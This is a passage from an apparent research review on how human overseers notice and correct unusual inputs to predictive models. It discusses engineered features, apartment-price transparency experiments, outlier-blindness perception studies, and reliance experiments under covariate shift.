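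Four variables is also about as many as people can relate to each other. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues gave 30 academics bar graphs showing how several variables interact and asked them to complete partial descriptions of the interactions, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The researchers designed the tasks so that people could not break them into smaller parts. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. Reading graphs is a different task from spotting an outlier, and an expert may treat a familiar combination as a single thing, as a doctor does with a syndrome, but an overseer is supposed to catch unfamiliar combinations.

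### Values calculated from other values

Many models use engineered features instead of raw data. Developers calculate these features, such as ratios, averages, logarithms and growth rates, because they often make predictions more accurate.

Suppose a shop sells between 1 and 40 units of a product each week. A model forecasts next week's sales from this week's sales and the growth ratio, which is this week's sales divided by last week's. In the training data, the ratio runs from 0.3 to 3. Last week the shop sold 2 units, and this week it sold 30. Both numbers are ordinary, but their ratio is 15, five times the largest in the training data.

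If the forecast is 0.8 times this week's sales plus 4 times the ratio, steady sales of 30 units a week give a forecast of 24 + 4 = 28. After the jump from 2 to 30, the forecast is 24 + 60 = 84, more than twice the shop's best week. The weight of 4 may have been sensible for the training data, where the ratio never added more than 12 units. A manager who sees only the weekly sales has no obvious reason to distrust the inputs, though a forecast of 84 might look strange.

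In the raw data, this is again a conditional outlier, because the training data contain nothing above 6 after a week with 2 sales. Dividing one week's sales by the other's turns the unusual combination into a single extreme number, which would make the outlier easier to spot for anyone who saw the ratio and knew its range. How extreme it looks depends on the developer's formula. If the model used the natural logarithm of the ratio, the new value would be 2.7, against a training maximum of 1.1. If it used the difference between the weeks, the new value would be 28, just above 26, the largest rise the training data could contain (from 14 to 40, for example).

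The opposite problem arises when the overseer sees the engineered value and doesn't know what is normal for it. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) gives log(humidity) as an example of a feature that people can read but may not be able to reason about. Most people would question a relative humidity of 200 per cent. Taking the natural logarithm turns 60 per cent into 4.1 and 200 per cent into 5.3, and few people would find anything wrong with 5.3.

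The flat with the low heating cost can be disguised in the same way. Principal component analysis, a common technique, replaces correlated features with weighted combinations of them. For area and heating cost, one of these is the difference between the two standardised values, divided by √2. The listing scores 2.1 on this feature, which has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. Somebody who knows the standard deviation can spot the outlier from this one number, but to anyone else 2.1 looks only mildly unusual.

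Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties a person may need a feature to have. Users can trace a "trackable" feature back to the raw data, and they can recalculate a "simulatable" one themselves. A feature called "test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it might be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. An overseer who doesn't know which calculation was used can't tell whether a value of 8 is high. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered even a brief definition, and only one measured interpretability with a user study.

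Their own evidence comes from working with users in five fields. Security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than features calculated from them, such as the number of failed requests. Clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience found some averaged features harder to interpret than the original signals. An average heart rate of 80, for example, could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 50 and 110. If the model receives only the average, both patients are inliers, but a clinician who looks at the pulse may notice the second patient's swings, which are missing from the model's input.

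Filled-in values can also hide an unusual case. Developers often replace a missing measurement with the average or some other plausible value, and satellite operators told Zytek and colleagues that they wanted to know which values were real. An average is the value least likely to look suspicious on its own. If a program fills in an average age of 41 for a man who has been drawing a pension for ten years, a range check on age won't catch the error, and the overseer has to compare the age with the pension to notice it.

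These are project reports, and nobody counted how many outliers the users missed, but they do show that experts struggled with the features even when the wording was plain. In child welfare, where screeners worked with a model of more than 400 features, most of their confusion and distrust came from the features themselves rather than the type of model or explanation. One remedy the researchers suggest for the overload is to add related features together, for example by showing one total instead of separate counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. The screener would have less to read, but the total could hide an unusual combination of the three.

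### When an outlier matters and when people see it

An outlier doesn't necessarily cause an error. Suppose a flat's price rises by 75,000 euros for each standard deviation of area and doesn't depend on heating cost. A model that has learned this will price the odd listing correctly, even though it has never seen one like it.

But because area and heating cost nearly always rise together, a model trained on few or noisy records may attribute half of the effect on price to each. It then adds 37,500 euros for each standard deviation of either. This makes little difference for most flats, where the typical error is about 17,000 euros, and the error is zero for a flat at (1.5, 1.5). For the listing at (1.5, −1.5), the two contributions cancel, so the model predicts an average price when the true one is 112,500 euros higher. The listing causes a large error in this model but is harmless in the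 other, and the overseer cannot tell from the input alone which will happen. Noticing the outlier is the second of the four steps, and judging whether it matters requires some idea of how the model uses the features.

People can also recognise some odd combinations at a glance because they know from ordinary life how the features are related. They can see that a height of 180 centimetres is strange for a six-year-old, or wonder about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, an example used in experiments that the next section describes. Domain knowledge may also help people explain an odd combination and correct for it. A shop manager who remembers that a late delivery left the shelf empty last week knows why sales went from 2 to 30, and can ignore the growth ratio and expect about 28 next week. Software that warns people about unusual feature values, as in the experiments of *Warnings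 and Endorsements*, may help when they lack this knowledge, but a warning based on each value's own range would not appear for the flat that is large and cheap to heat.

Domain knowledge can also mislead people. An estate agent may look at that flat, remember that new buildings are well insulated, and correctly conclude that 600 euros is normal. But if the training data contain only sales from before such buildings existed, the flat is still an outlier for the model, and the agent has explained away the one reason to question the model's price.

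## The apartment price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people catch a model's errors more easily when they can see how it calculates a price. In three of the four, people who could see the calculation corrected the model less on odd apartments than people who saw only the result. The researchers had expected the opposite when they designed the first experiment. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

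The first experiment had 1,250 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. For each apartment they saw eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

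Four groups of about 250 people also had the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results. Two of these groups saw a model with two features and the other two saw a model with eight. Within each pair, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only a box labelled "model". A fifth group had no model. The two-feature version was

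price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature version kept these numbers and added coefficients for the other six features. Each version explained 82 per cent of the variation in sale prices. With one exception, described below, the researchers used only apartments for which both versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the model looked on the screen.

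Participants first practised on ten apartments. They saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate, and then learned the actual price. In the test, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Everyone received $2.50, however accurate they were.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The twelfth had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet (about 67 square metres). The two-feature formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The same apartment with one bathroom would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the prediction. The bathroom coefficient causes little error in ordinary apartments, probably because extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms and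 a grander home, which was not the case here.

This apartment is a conditional outlier. Three bathrooms would be unremarkable in a large family home but are very strange in a home with one bedroom. The twenty ordinary apartments participants had seen by then gave them some basis for knowing this. Six had one bedroom, and all six had only one bathroom. The five with two bathrooms all had at least two bedrooms and at least 1,140 square feet.

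Every participant could see the number of bedrooms, including those whose model used only bathrooms and floor area. Psychologists call it the broken-leg problem when a person has relevant information that a model doesn't use. For example, a formula may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person.

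None of the twenty ordinary apartments had three bathrooms, so that value was also new to the participants, which should have made the apartment easier to notice. The eleventh apartment is a purer case of ordinary values in an odd combination. It was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet that sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. It was the only apartment for which the two models showed different prices.

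Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the twelfth apartment because their data contained no odd apartment for which both versions of the model made the same large mistake. It therefore has no true price, but they were confident that $1.5 million was too high, and real sales support them. The eight real one-bedroom apartments in the four experiments sold for between $525,000 and $1.17 million.

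### How far people departed from the model

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who had a model were wrong by about $230,000 to $250,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. They would have done better still by copying the model, since the two-feature model's average error on these apartments was about $178,000. Seeing the simple two-feature formula also improved people's understanding of the model, at least in the sense that they could predict its output best. Their guesses missed it by $132,000 on average, while the other three groups missed by between $206,000 and $261,000.

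Seeing the model's coefficients did not help people price the twelfth apartment. The group that saw two coefficients estimated its price at $1.48 million on average, only $20,000 below the model's price. The group that saw eight coefficients averaged $1.38 million, and the two groups with hidden coefficients averaged $1.36 million and $1.25 million. People who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's price, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). All four averages were above the price of the most expensive real one-bedroom apartment in the experiments. The group with no model gave lower estimates than the other four groups.

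People who saw coefficients followed the model more closely only on the unusual apartments, where they should have followed it less. On the ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from the model's by about $160,000, slightly more than the $148,000 for the other participants, so a general increase in trust doesn't explain this result.

The results for the eleventh apartment are less clear. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw coefficients ended up further from the true price. Both findings may be right, because the researchers measured the distance from the model's price without regard to direction. Someone who raises a price of $1.2 million to $1.5 million departs from the model as far as someone who lowers it to $900,000, but only the second person has moved towards the true price. On this apartment,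 people with a model did better than the model and worse than people without one. The prediction had pulled their estimates up, and they corrected only part of the error.

New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere in the country, so in the second experiment the researchers divided all the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American ones. They recruited 750 new participants. The pattern was the same. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment at $150,000. The groups that saw coefficients averaged $146,000 and $136,000, and the groups that did not averaged $132,000 and $122,000.

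### Overload or anchoring

One of two explanations that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment, so that they don't notice its odd mix of rooms. The researchers used the term to mean a limit on what people notice on a display, not on how much they can hold in mind.

The other explanation was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number already in view. When participants gave their final estimate, their own guess of the model's output was still on the screen. This guess was high for people who knew the model's formula, because they had predicted the output well, and lower for those who didn't know the formula, because they had often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

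The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, changed the order of events. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates, with their first estimate on the screen. This time, visible coefficients did not significantly affect the estimates for either odd apartment.

The researchers had chosen this order because of a small trial run, in which people made a first estimate for one apartment, saw the model, revised their estimate, and went on to the next. Participants who could see the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates close to the model's predictions. They had probably learned the coefficients and begun to price apartments in the same way. Comparing a model's output with one's own judgement, the safeguard described in the first section, can therefore fail if an overseer's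 judgement has come to resemble the model, because the two will agree even when both are wrong.

The main purpose of the third experiment was to measure how far people move towards advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.26 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.6. The group averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, so people typically moved a little more than halfway toward the prediction. They gave the advice about as much weight when the researchers attributed it to a "human expert".

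The third experiment could not show which explanation was right, because it changed two things at once. Participants looked carefully at each apartment before the model appeared, which would reduce overload, and they had a different number in view when they decided, which would change the anchor.

### A message about the unusual combination

In the fourth experiment, 800 new participants used the two-feature model without first having to guess its output, which removed the anchor that had differed between the groups. Half the participants saw the coefficients. Half of each group also saw a message in red above the odd apartments, which said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider this when making their predictions.

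The two odd apartments were both invented, and each had one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the 726-square-foot apartment from the earlier experiments. The other was only 350 square feet, about the size of a large hotel room, and the model priced it at $1.1 million. The table gives the average estimates.

| Apartment and model's price | Message | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
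| 726 sq ft, $1.5 million | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 sq ft, $1.5 million | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 sq ft, $1.1 million | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 sq ft, $1.1 million | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected less, taking about $70,000 off each price, compared with about $180,000 for people who didn't see them. The message roughly tripled the correction among people who saw the coefficients, to $230,000 for the larger apartment and $210,000 for the smaller one. It had a smaller effect on people who didn't see them, who already corrected more. With the message, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either apartment.

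This result fits the overload explanation well. If the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, a red sentence about the layout should cancel the distraction, and it did. The result is also evidence that anchoring on a guess of the model's output isn't the full explanation, because the difference between the groups reappeared in an experiment where nobody made such a guess.

I would still not treat overload as established, and the best reason for doubt lies in the first two experiments.

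In both experiments, people who saw eight coefficients corrected the model's high price for the three-bathroom apartment more than people who saw two. Anchoring explains this better than overload does, since the two-coefficient group could work out the model's price most accurately. Overload should have hurt the eight-coefficient group most, because their display held the most numbers.

A third possibility is that the formula gave people a reason to accept the price. Someone who notices three bathrooms and sees "$350,000" beside the word "bathrooms" may conclude that the model already accounts for them. That person has noticed the oddity but misjudged whether it makes the prediction wrong. The message would help here too, because it prompts people to consider the combination of rooms separately. The fourth experiment can't distinguish this explanation from overload.

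Even with the message, people probably corrected too little. Their average estimate for the larger apartment, $1.27 million, was still above every real one-bedroom sale in the experiments. If its true price were $900,000, they should have corrected by $600,000, but they corrected by less than two-fifths of that. They knew the apartment was unusual and mostly adjusted in the right direction, but they had no good way to work out how much to adjust.

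### How much follows for human oversight

The participants were lay people doing a short task for a flat fee, so they had nothing to gain from answering carefully. An estate agent would probably have recognized that three bathrooms in 350 square feet was implausible. On the other hand, the task was easier than most real oversight. The apartments had only eight features, all familiar, and the practice round had shown participants what ordinary apartments looked like and how the model priced them. An overseer who works with fifty features and has never seen the training data has a harder job.

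In the first three experiments, the odd apartments always came last because people are known to lose trust in a model after seeing it make a mistake. This order can't explain the differences between groups, since it was the same for everyone. But it may have led people to correct the model less overall, because they had just worked through twenty apartments on which staying close to the model's predictions was a good policy. Overseers also often meet outliers after a long run of ordinary cases.

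A more serious limit is that all the unusual apartments in the experiments have too many bathrooms, and the model overprices every one. A person who lowered the price of anything unusual would have seemed good at catching the model's errors here, but would make good predictions worse elsewhere. The message also appeared only with apartments that the model had overpriced. It made people depart further from the model's price, but the experiments do not show whether it made them better at deciding when to depart. A later section covers experiments that test warnings more fully.

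Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues inferred from the price estimates whether participants had noticed the odd layout. They acknowledge that they had no record of how participants reasoned. The same estimate could come from people who would need different kinds of help. Someone who estimated $1.5 million might never have looked at the bedrooms, might have thought that three bathrooms justified the price, or might have found the price absurd but assumed that the model was more accurate than their own judgment.

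The visible coefficients did help the researchers find the model's weakness. They could see that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms when nothing else changed, and they used this to design the odd apartments. They had time, technical training and a reason to look for errors. A formula can therefore help someone who inspects a model before its release and still hinder someone who has to judge one apartment after another.

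### Later results on transparency

More recent experiments have had mixed results, and none repeats the test with odd combinations of features. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Some saw graphs of how each feature affected the model's prediction, and others saw no explanation. The graphs had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model or on how accurate their predictions were. This matches the results for ordinary apartments, but the study did not test unusual inputs.

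A smaller study with the same kind of task is more encouraging. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on too little data, so that some of its graphs had implausible shapes, such as higher demand for bicycles in strong winds. The 42 participants saw these graphs and practised on sixteen cases, learning the true answer each time. On new cases, their average error was 99 bicycles, while the model's was 121. They then had to pick, from six options, the range of a feature in which the model was least reliable. They chose correctly about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

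So people can sometimes find and correct the weak regions of a transparent model. But the study had no group without graphs, so the improvement may have come from the practice or from common knowledge about cycling. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers told participants that the model was flawed, paid a bonus for accuracy, and chose practice cases so that the model predicted half of them badly. The weak regions were ranges of a single feature, which a graph of that feature can show. A graph of bathrooms alone would not show that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment.

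Explanations in words can mislead people in a similar way to visible coefficients. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more a language model's explanations convinced users that an answer was right, the worse users became at detecting wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several forms of AI support and found that their effects depended strongly on the task, so the size of the effect in the apartment experiments is a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital or a bank.

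## Experiments on how people perceive rare values

In the apartment experiments, even people who had just read that a layout was unusual probably corrected the model's price by too little. One possible reason is that people judge poorly how far an unusual value lies from the usual ones. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2022), in *Outlier blindness*, argue that people perceive a value they seldom expect less precisely than an expected one, and as less extreme than it is. The name is a little misleading, because the theory concerns how well people judge the size of an outlier they are looking at, not whether they notice it.

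### Efficient coding

The theory builds on efficient coding, a principle from neuroscience. The brain has a finite number of neurons, and each can vary its activity only within limits, so the brain can't represent every value finely. According to the principle, it devotes most of its capacity to the values it encounters most often. Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, give the example of walking from a dark room into a bright one. People briefly can't see because their perception is still tuned to the dark.

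In Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford's model, a value x, such as the floor area of a flat, produces an internal signal that varies randomly around an average m(x) with standard deviation σ. A person who compares two flats judges the one with the larger signal to be larger. If x₂ is really larger than x₁, the chance of a mistake is

Φ(−(m(x₂) − m(x₁)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Mistakes are therefore rare when the average signals for the two values are far apart.

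Because capacity is limited, m(x) can rise only from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum. If it rises steeply over one range of values, it must be nearly flat elsewhere. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford show that when the noise is small, people make the fewest mistakes if the slope of m(x) is proportional to f(x), the density of the values they expect. The signal is then in effect a noisy record of a value's percentile among the expected values.

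Suppose an agent is used to flats that average 60 square metres with a standard deviation of 15, and m(x) has a range of 10σ. Flats of 55 and 65 square metres are at about the 37th and 63rd percentiles. Their average signals are 2.6σ apart, so the agent would mix them up about 3 per cent of the time. Flats of 100 and 110 square metres are both above the 99th percentile, and their average signals are only 0.03σ apart. The agent would mix them up 49 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The example concerns the agent's impression of size, since anyone who reads the two figures knows which is larger.

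The effect is weaker when the goal of perception is to estimate values rather than to rank them. The slope is proportional to f(x) when the goal is to rank two values correctly. It is proportional to the cube root of f(x) when the goal is to estimate a value with the smallest average squared error, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Three standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, the slope is about 1 per cent of its peak for ranking and 22 per cent for estimation.

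The model also implies that people underestimate how extreme an outlier is. A sensible estimate combines the signal with what the person already expects, so it stays close to the usual values when the signal carries little information. For a normal distribution, this bias is negligible within half a standard deviation of the mean but grows quickly beyond one. The average estimate also has an upper limit, however large the true value is. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford suggest that this bias contributed to investors neglecting risk before the 2008 financial crisis. After years of calm markets, a loss of a given size lies more standard deviations from the average, so investors would underestimate it more. They did not test this on investors, whose choices also depend on how much risk they are willing to take.

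### Shades of grey

They tested the theory on 63 undergraduates at the University of New South Wales, using shades of grey. On each of 1,128 trials, a student saw two grey rectangles and had two seconds to click on the darker one, or on an equals sign if they matched. The two shades were usually one step apart on a 12-shade scale, and they matched in 13 per cent of trials. Students earned more for performing better, about $44 on average.

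To create expectations, the researchers showed each student 40 trials with shades from one part of the scale, such as 2 to 5, and then a pair at least three standard deviations from the average of those trials, such as 8 and 9. At another point in the session, the same student compared 8 and 9 after 40 trials with shades close to them. Using the same pair both times matters because, as Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford point out, shades at the ends of the scale are harder to tell apart whatever the student expects. Each student made 24 such pairs of comparisons.

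The students were right 79 per cent of the time when they expected the shades and 61 per cent of the time when the same shades were outliers. Sixty of the 63 did worse on the outliers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new students, changing either the number of trials before the test or the time allowed.

| Trials before the test | Time to answer | Students | Correct when shades were unexpected | Correct when shades were expected |
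|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 seconds | 63 | 61% | 79% |
| 40 | 4 seconds | 33 | 72% | 84% |
| 5 | 2 seconds | 31 | 72% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 35 | 73% | 73% |

Three trials were too few to create an expectation, and accuracy was the same in both conditions. Five trials were enough to produce a small effect. Compared with the three-trial group, students who had 40 trials were 6 percentage points better on expected shades and 12 points worse on unexpected ones. The groups contained different students, but the pattern fits the theory's trade-off, in which people perceive common values more finely and rare ones less finely as a result. Doubling the time improved accuracy but left most of the gap.

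After 40 pale pairs, the students were less able to tell one dark grey from another. The experiment did not test whether people notice outliers, and a dark pair was presumably obvious by then. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford distinguish this effect from inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something unexpected at all. The result is also contrary to the "oddball effect", in which people perceive a surprising item better because it attracts attention.

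The experiment also did not test whether outliers seem less extreme than they are, because no student had to estimate how dark a shade was. Only the model supports that part of the claim. Since eyes adjust to brightness, a result about shades of grey may not apply to the figures on an overseer's screen.

### Payoffs and printed numbers

Frydman and Jin tested the same principle with numbers. They asked 150 students to say as quickly as possible whether a two-digit number was above or below 65. The numbers ran from 56 to 74 in the narrow condition and from 31 to 99 in the wide one. On the numbers that appeared in both, students were right 95.0 per cent of the time in the narrow condition and 92.3 per cent in the wide one, where they also answered slightly more slowly.

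Recent experience seems to affect how people process even clearly printed digits, but the effect is small. The numbers from 56 to 74 are also in the middle of the wide range and only appear less often there, so they are not outliers in either condition. The result therefore supports efficient coding in general more than it supports poor perception of extreme values.

The same students also chose between a guaranteed payment and a 50 per cent chance of a larger one. Adding a dollar to the guaranteed payment raised the chance that they chose it by 18.6 percentage points when payments came from a narrow range, and by 13.7 points when they came from a wide range.

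An earlier draft, *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (Frydman and Jin, 2018), comes closer to testing how people perceive outliers. 34 participants made 480 similar choices in blocks of 60. The payoffs were widely spread in one block and tightly clustered in the next. When a wide block followed a narrow one, about 30 per cent of the choices had a ratio of risky to certain payoff more than three standard deviations from the previous block's average. At first, participants' choices responded less to differences among these extreme ratios than to differences among ordinary ones.

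Frydman and Jin report that this sensitivity to extreme payoffs grew with exposure, but the evidence is weak. The increase from the first half of a block to the second was not statistically significant. It was significant only when they compared the first ten or fewer trials with the last ten or fewer.

A reanalysis of the later data casts more doubt on the idea that participants gradually learned which payoffs were common. Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, examined the choices of the 150 students trial by trial and found no sign that the effect of frequency grew. Once they accounted for the previous trial's payoffs, the difference between the narrow and wide conditions was no longer significant. They conclude that the students were reacting to the payoffs they had just seen.

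Hertel and colleagues also criticize Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford for not examining performance across trials. The objection is weaker against their work, because the effect on shades of grey was absent after three trials, small after five and large after 40. If only the last trial influenced people, the effect should have been about the same each time. If recency does explain the results with payoffs, an overseer's sense of what is normal may depend on the last few cases, which are an even worse guide to a model's training data than a longer run of cases.

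Telling people the range of values may do little to change this. *Adaptation Through Experience or Description* (Frydman and Jin, 2025) reports a later experiment in which randomly chosen participants were told about the distribution of payoffs before they began. The experiment again found strong evidence of efficient coding but no detectable effect of the information, perhaps because experience quickly outweighed it. An agent can still learn from a data sheet that a flat of 200 square metres is outside the training range, but probably won't gain a finer sense of how far outside it is.

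### Why rare events can also loom large

Other research finds that people give extreme events too much weight. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) cites the 38 per cent of Americans who said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas. The paper proposes that people estimate the value of an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes, and that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants.

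Thinking of extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose an action carries a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 euros and otherwise costs nothing, so the average loss is 100 euros. Someone who imagines ten outcomes in proportion to their probability will miss the loss about nine times out of ten and estimate the average loss at zero. Otherwise they will estimate it at 1,000 euros or more. Thinking of the large loss more often, and then discounting it, makes the estimates less erratic but biases them towards the extreme outcome.

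Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford offer one way to reconcile the two findings. When people read the probabilities of outcomes, they may overestimate small probabilities, just as they underestimate large losses. The first error can outweigh the second, so that the rare outcome gets too much weight. When people learn from experience, they have no stated probability to misperceive, so only the second error remains. This can't be the whole answer, because *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) also applies its model to decisions from experience.

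The findings are easier to combine if noticing that something is extreme and judging how extreme it is are different abilities. Lieder and colleagues explain which events come to mind, while the experiment with shades of grey measured how finely people distinguish rare values. An estate agent may remember a 200-square-metre flat for years and still have only a vague idea of how differently to price flats of 150 and 250 square metres. Lieder and colleagues also use "extreme" to mean a large gain or loss, whereas a shade of grey only had to be rare. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford's equations allow for sharper perception where the stakes rise steeply, but in their worked example this only reduces the blindness to large losses.

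If this reading is right, an overseer could notice an outlier and still fail at the last of the four steps, correcting by the right amount. Mild and severe outliers would get similar corrections. The reading is a conjecture, because the students who compared shades of grey never had to say whether a shade was unusual, or how unusual it was.

### Rare for the person or rare for the model

In the experiments on efficient coding, a value was rare relative to what the participant had recently seen, whereas an overseer has to find inputs that are rare in the model's training data. Because recent experience changes what seems rare, a lasting covariate shift could become harder to notice as it continues. The first large flat an agency takes on may surprise the agent, but the twentieth probably won't, even though the model's training data hasn't changed. Experience with large flats should make the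 agent better at judging their prices independently, but also give the agent less reason to wonder whether the model was trained on such flats. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford say their theory can't determine how long a new development stays surprising.

Efficient coding also predicts little about conditional outliers. In the earlier example of the large flat that is cheap to heat, the floor area and heating cost are both familiar values, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect the agent to misperceive either.

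People can compensate for poor perception by calculating explicitly. In their 2018 draft, Frydman and Jin warn against applying their model to high-stakes decisions that people make this way, and Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford expect that people who know about outlier blindness can learn to correct for it. An agent who subtracts the mean of 60 from the flat's 200 and divides by the standard deviation of 15 finds that the flat is more than nine standard deviations above the mean, however large it feels. But this calculation is useful for overseeing the deployed model only if the mean and standard deviation are those of its training data.

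## Two experiments on reliance under covariate shift

In two experiments from 2021, researchers observed people using the same model on inliers and outliers to see whether they relied on it less for outliers. The results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues predicted that people would accept fewer of a model's mistakes on outliers. They found some support for this when people predicted reoffending, but not when they guessed professions. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that people relied on a model more on outliers. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the model, and people can agree with a model without relying on it.

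### Models trained without young defendants

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. The first used US Department of Justice records on 40,551 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009, known as the ICPSR data. Participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the second task, which used the COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Both tasks had seven features, including the defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record. In the third task, participants read a short biography from the web and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

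The researchers created outliers by excluding younger defendants and shorter biographies from the training data. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model only on texts of at least 281 characters, which is two or three sentences. All three models were linear.

Liu and colleagues chose these divisions because they made the models' accuracy fall the most. They also tried dividing the ICPSR and biography data by gender, but accuracy differed by only 1 percentage point on ICPSR and 3 on the biographies. A model can therefore do almost as well on a group missing from its training data as on the group it learned from.

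Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 216 in each of six conditions. Every participant judged ten inliers and ten outliers, drawn at random from pools of 180 each. "Static" help consisted of the model's prediction and colours showing which features or words had pushed the prediction, and in which direction. "Interactive" help also let participants change the input and see how the prediction changed.

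| Condition | Help during practice | Help during the test |
|---|---|---|
| None/None | None | None |
| Static/None | Static | None |
| Interactive/None | Interactive | None |
| Static/Static | Static | Static |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive | Static |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive | Interactive |

Participants saw the model's predictions during the test in only three of the six conditions. People in the None/None condition never saw the model, so their results show how well people do without it.

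### The gap narrowed, but people did not beat the model

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from people in the None/None condition and from the model on the same cases.

| Task | People, inliers | Model, inliers | People, outliers | Model, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Biographies | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

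The models did worse on outliers in all three tasks. People also did worse in the two reoffending tasks, but their accuracy fell by only about 5 points, compared with 13 for the model on ICPSR and 9 on COMPAS. Both may have done worse because young defendants have had less time to build up a criminal record, which leaves less information to base a prediction on. On young defendants, neither people nor models did much better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. On the biographies, people did better on short texts than on long ones.

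Liu and colleagues then compared people in each condition with the model. On inliers, people did significantly worse than the model in every condition of every task, so they would have scored higher by copying it. On outliers, they still did significantly worse in the biographies task. They did slightly better than the model in four of the six conditions on ICPSR and in one on COMPAS, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

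The gap between people and the model was smaller on outliers in nearly every condition. Liu and colleagues point out that this could happen even if people behaved exactly the same way on both kinds of case, because the model's performance was easier to match on outliers.

Suppose a model is right on a share m of cases, and a person overrules a share r of its right predictions and a share w of its wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right one, so the person's accuracy is

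m(1 − r) + (1 − m)w.

This is higher than m only if w/r is greater than m/(1 − m). On ICPSR inliers, where m is 0.684, people have to overrule wrong predictions at least 2.2 times as often as right ones to beat the model. On ICPSR outliers, where m is 0.55, 1.2 times is enough. Someone who overrules 30 per cent of wrong predictions and 20 per cent of right ones would score about 4 percentage points below the model on the inliers and 2.5 above it on the outliers, without noticing any difference between inliers and outliers.

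To improve on the model's accuracy, people have to be more selective about overruling it on the biographies, because the model was right more often and because someone who overrules a wrong profession may pick another wrong one. Even on the short biographies, they would have to overrule wrong predictions more than 3.3 times as often as right ones.

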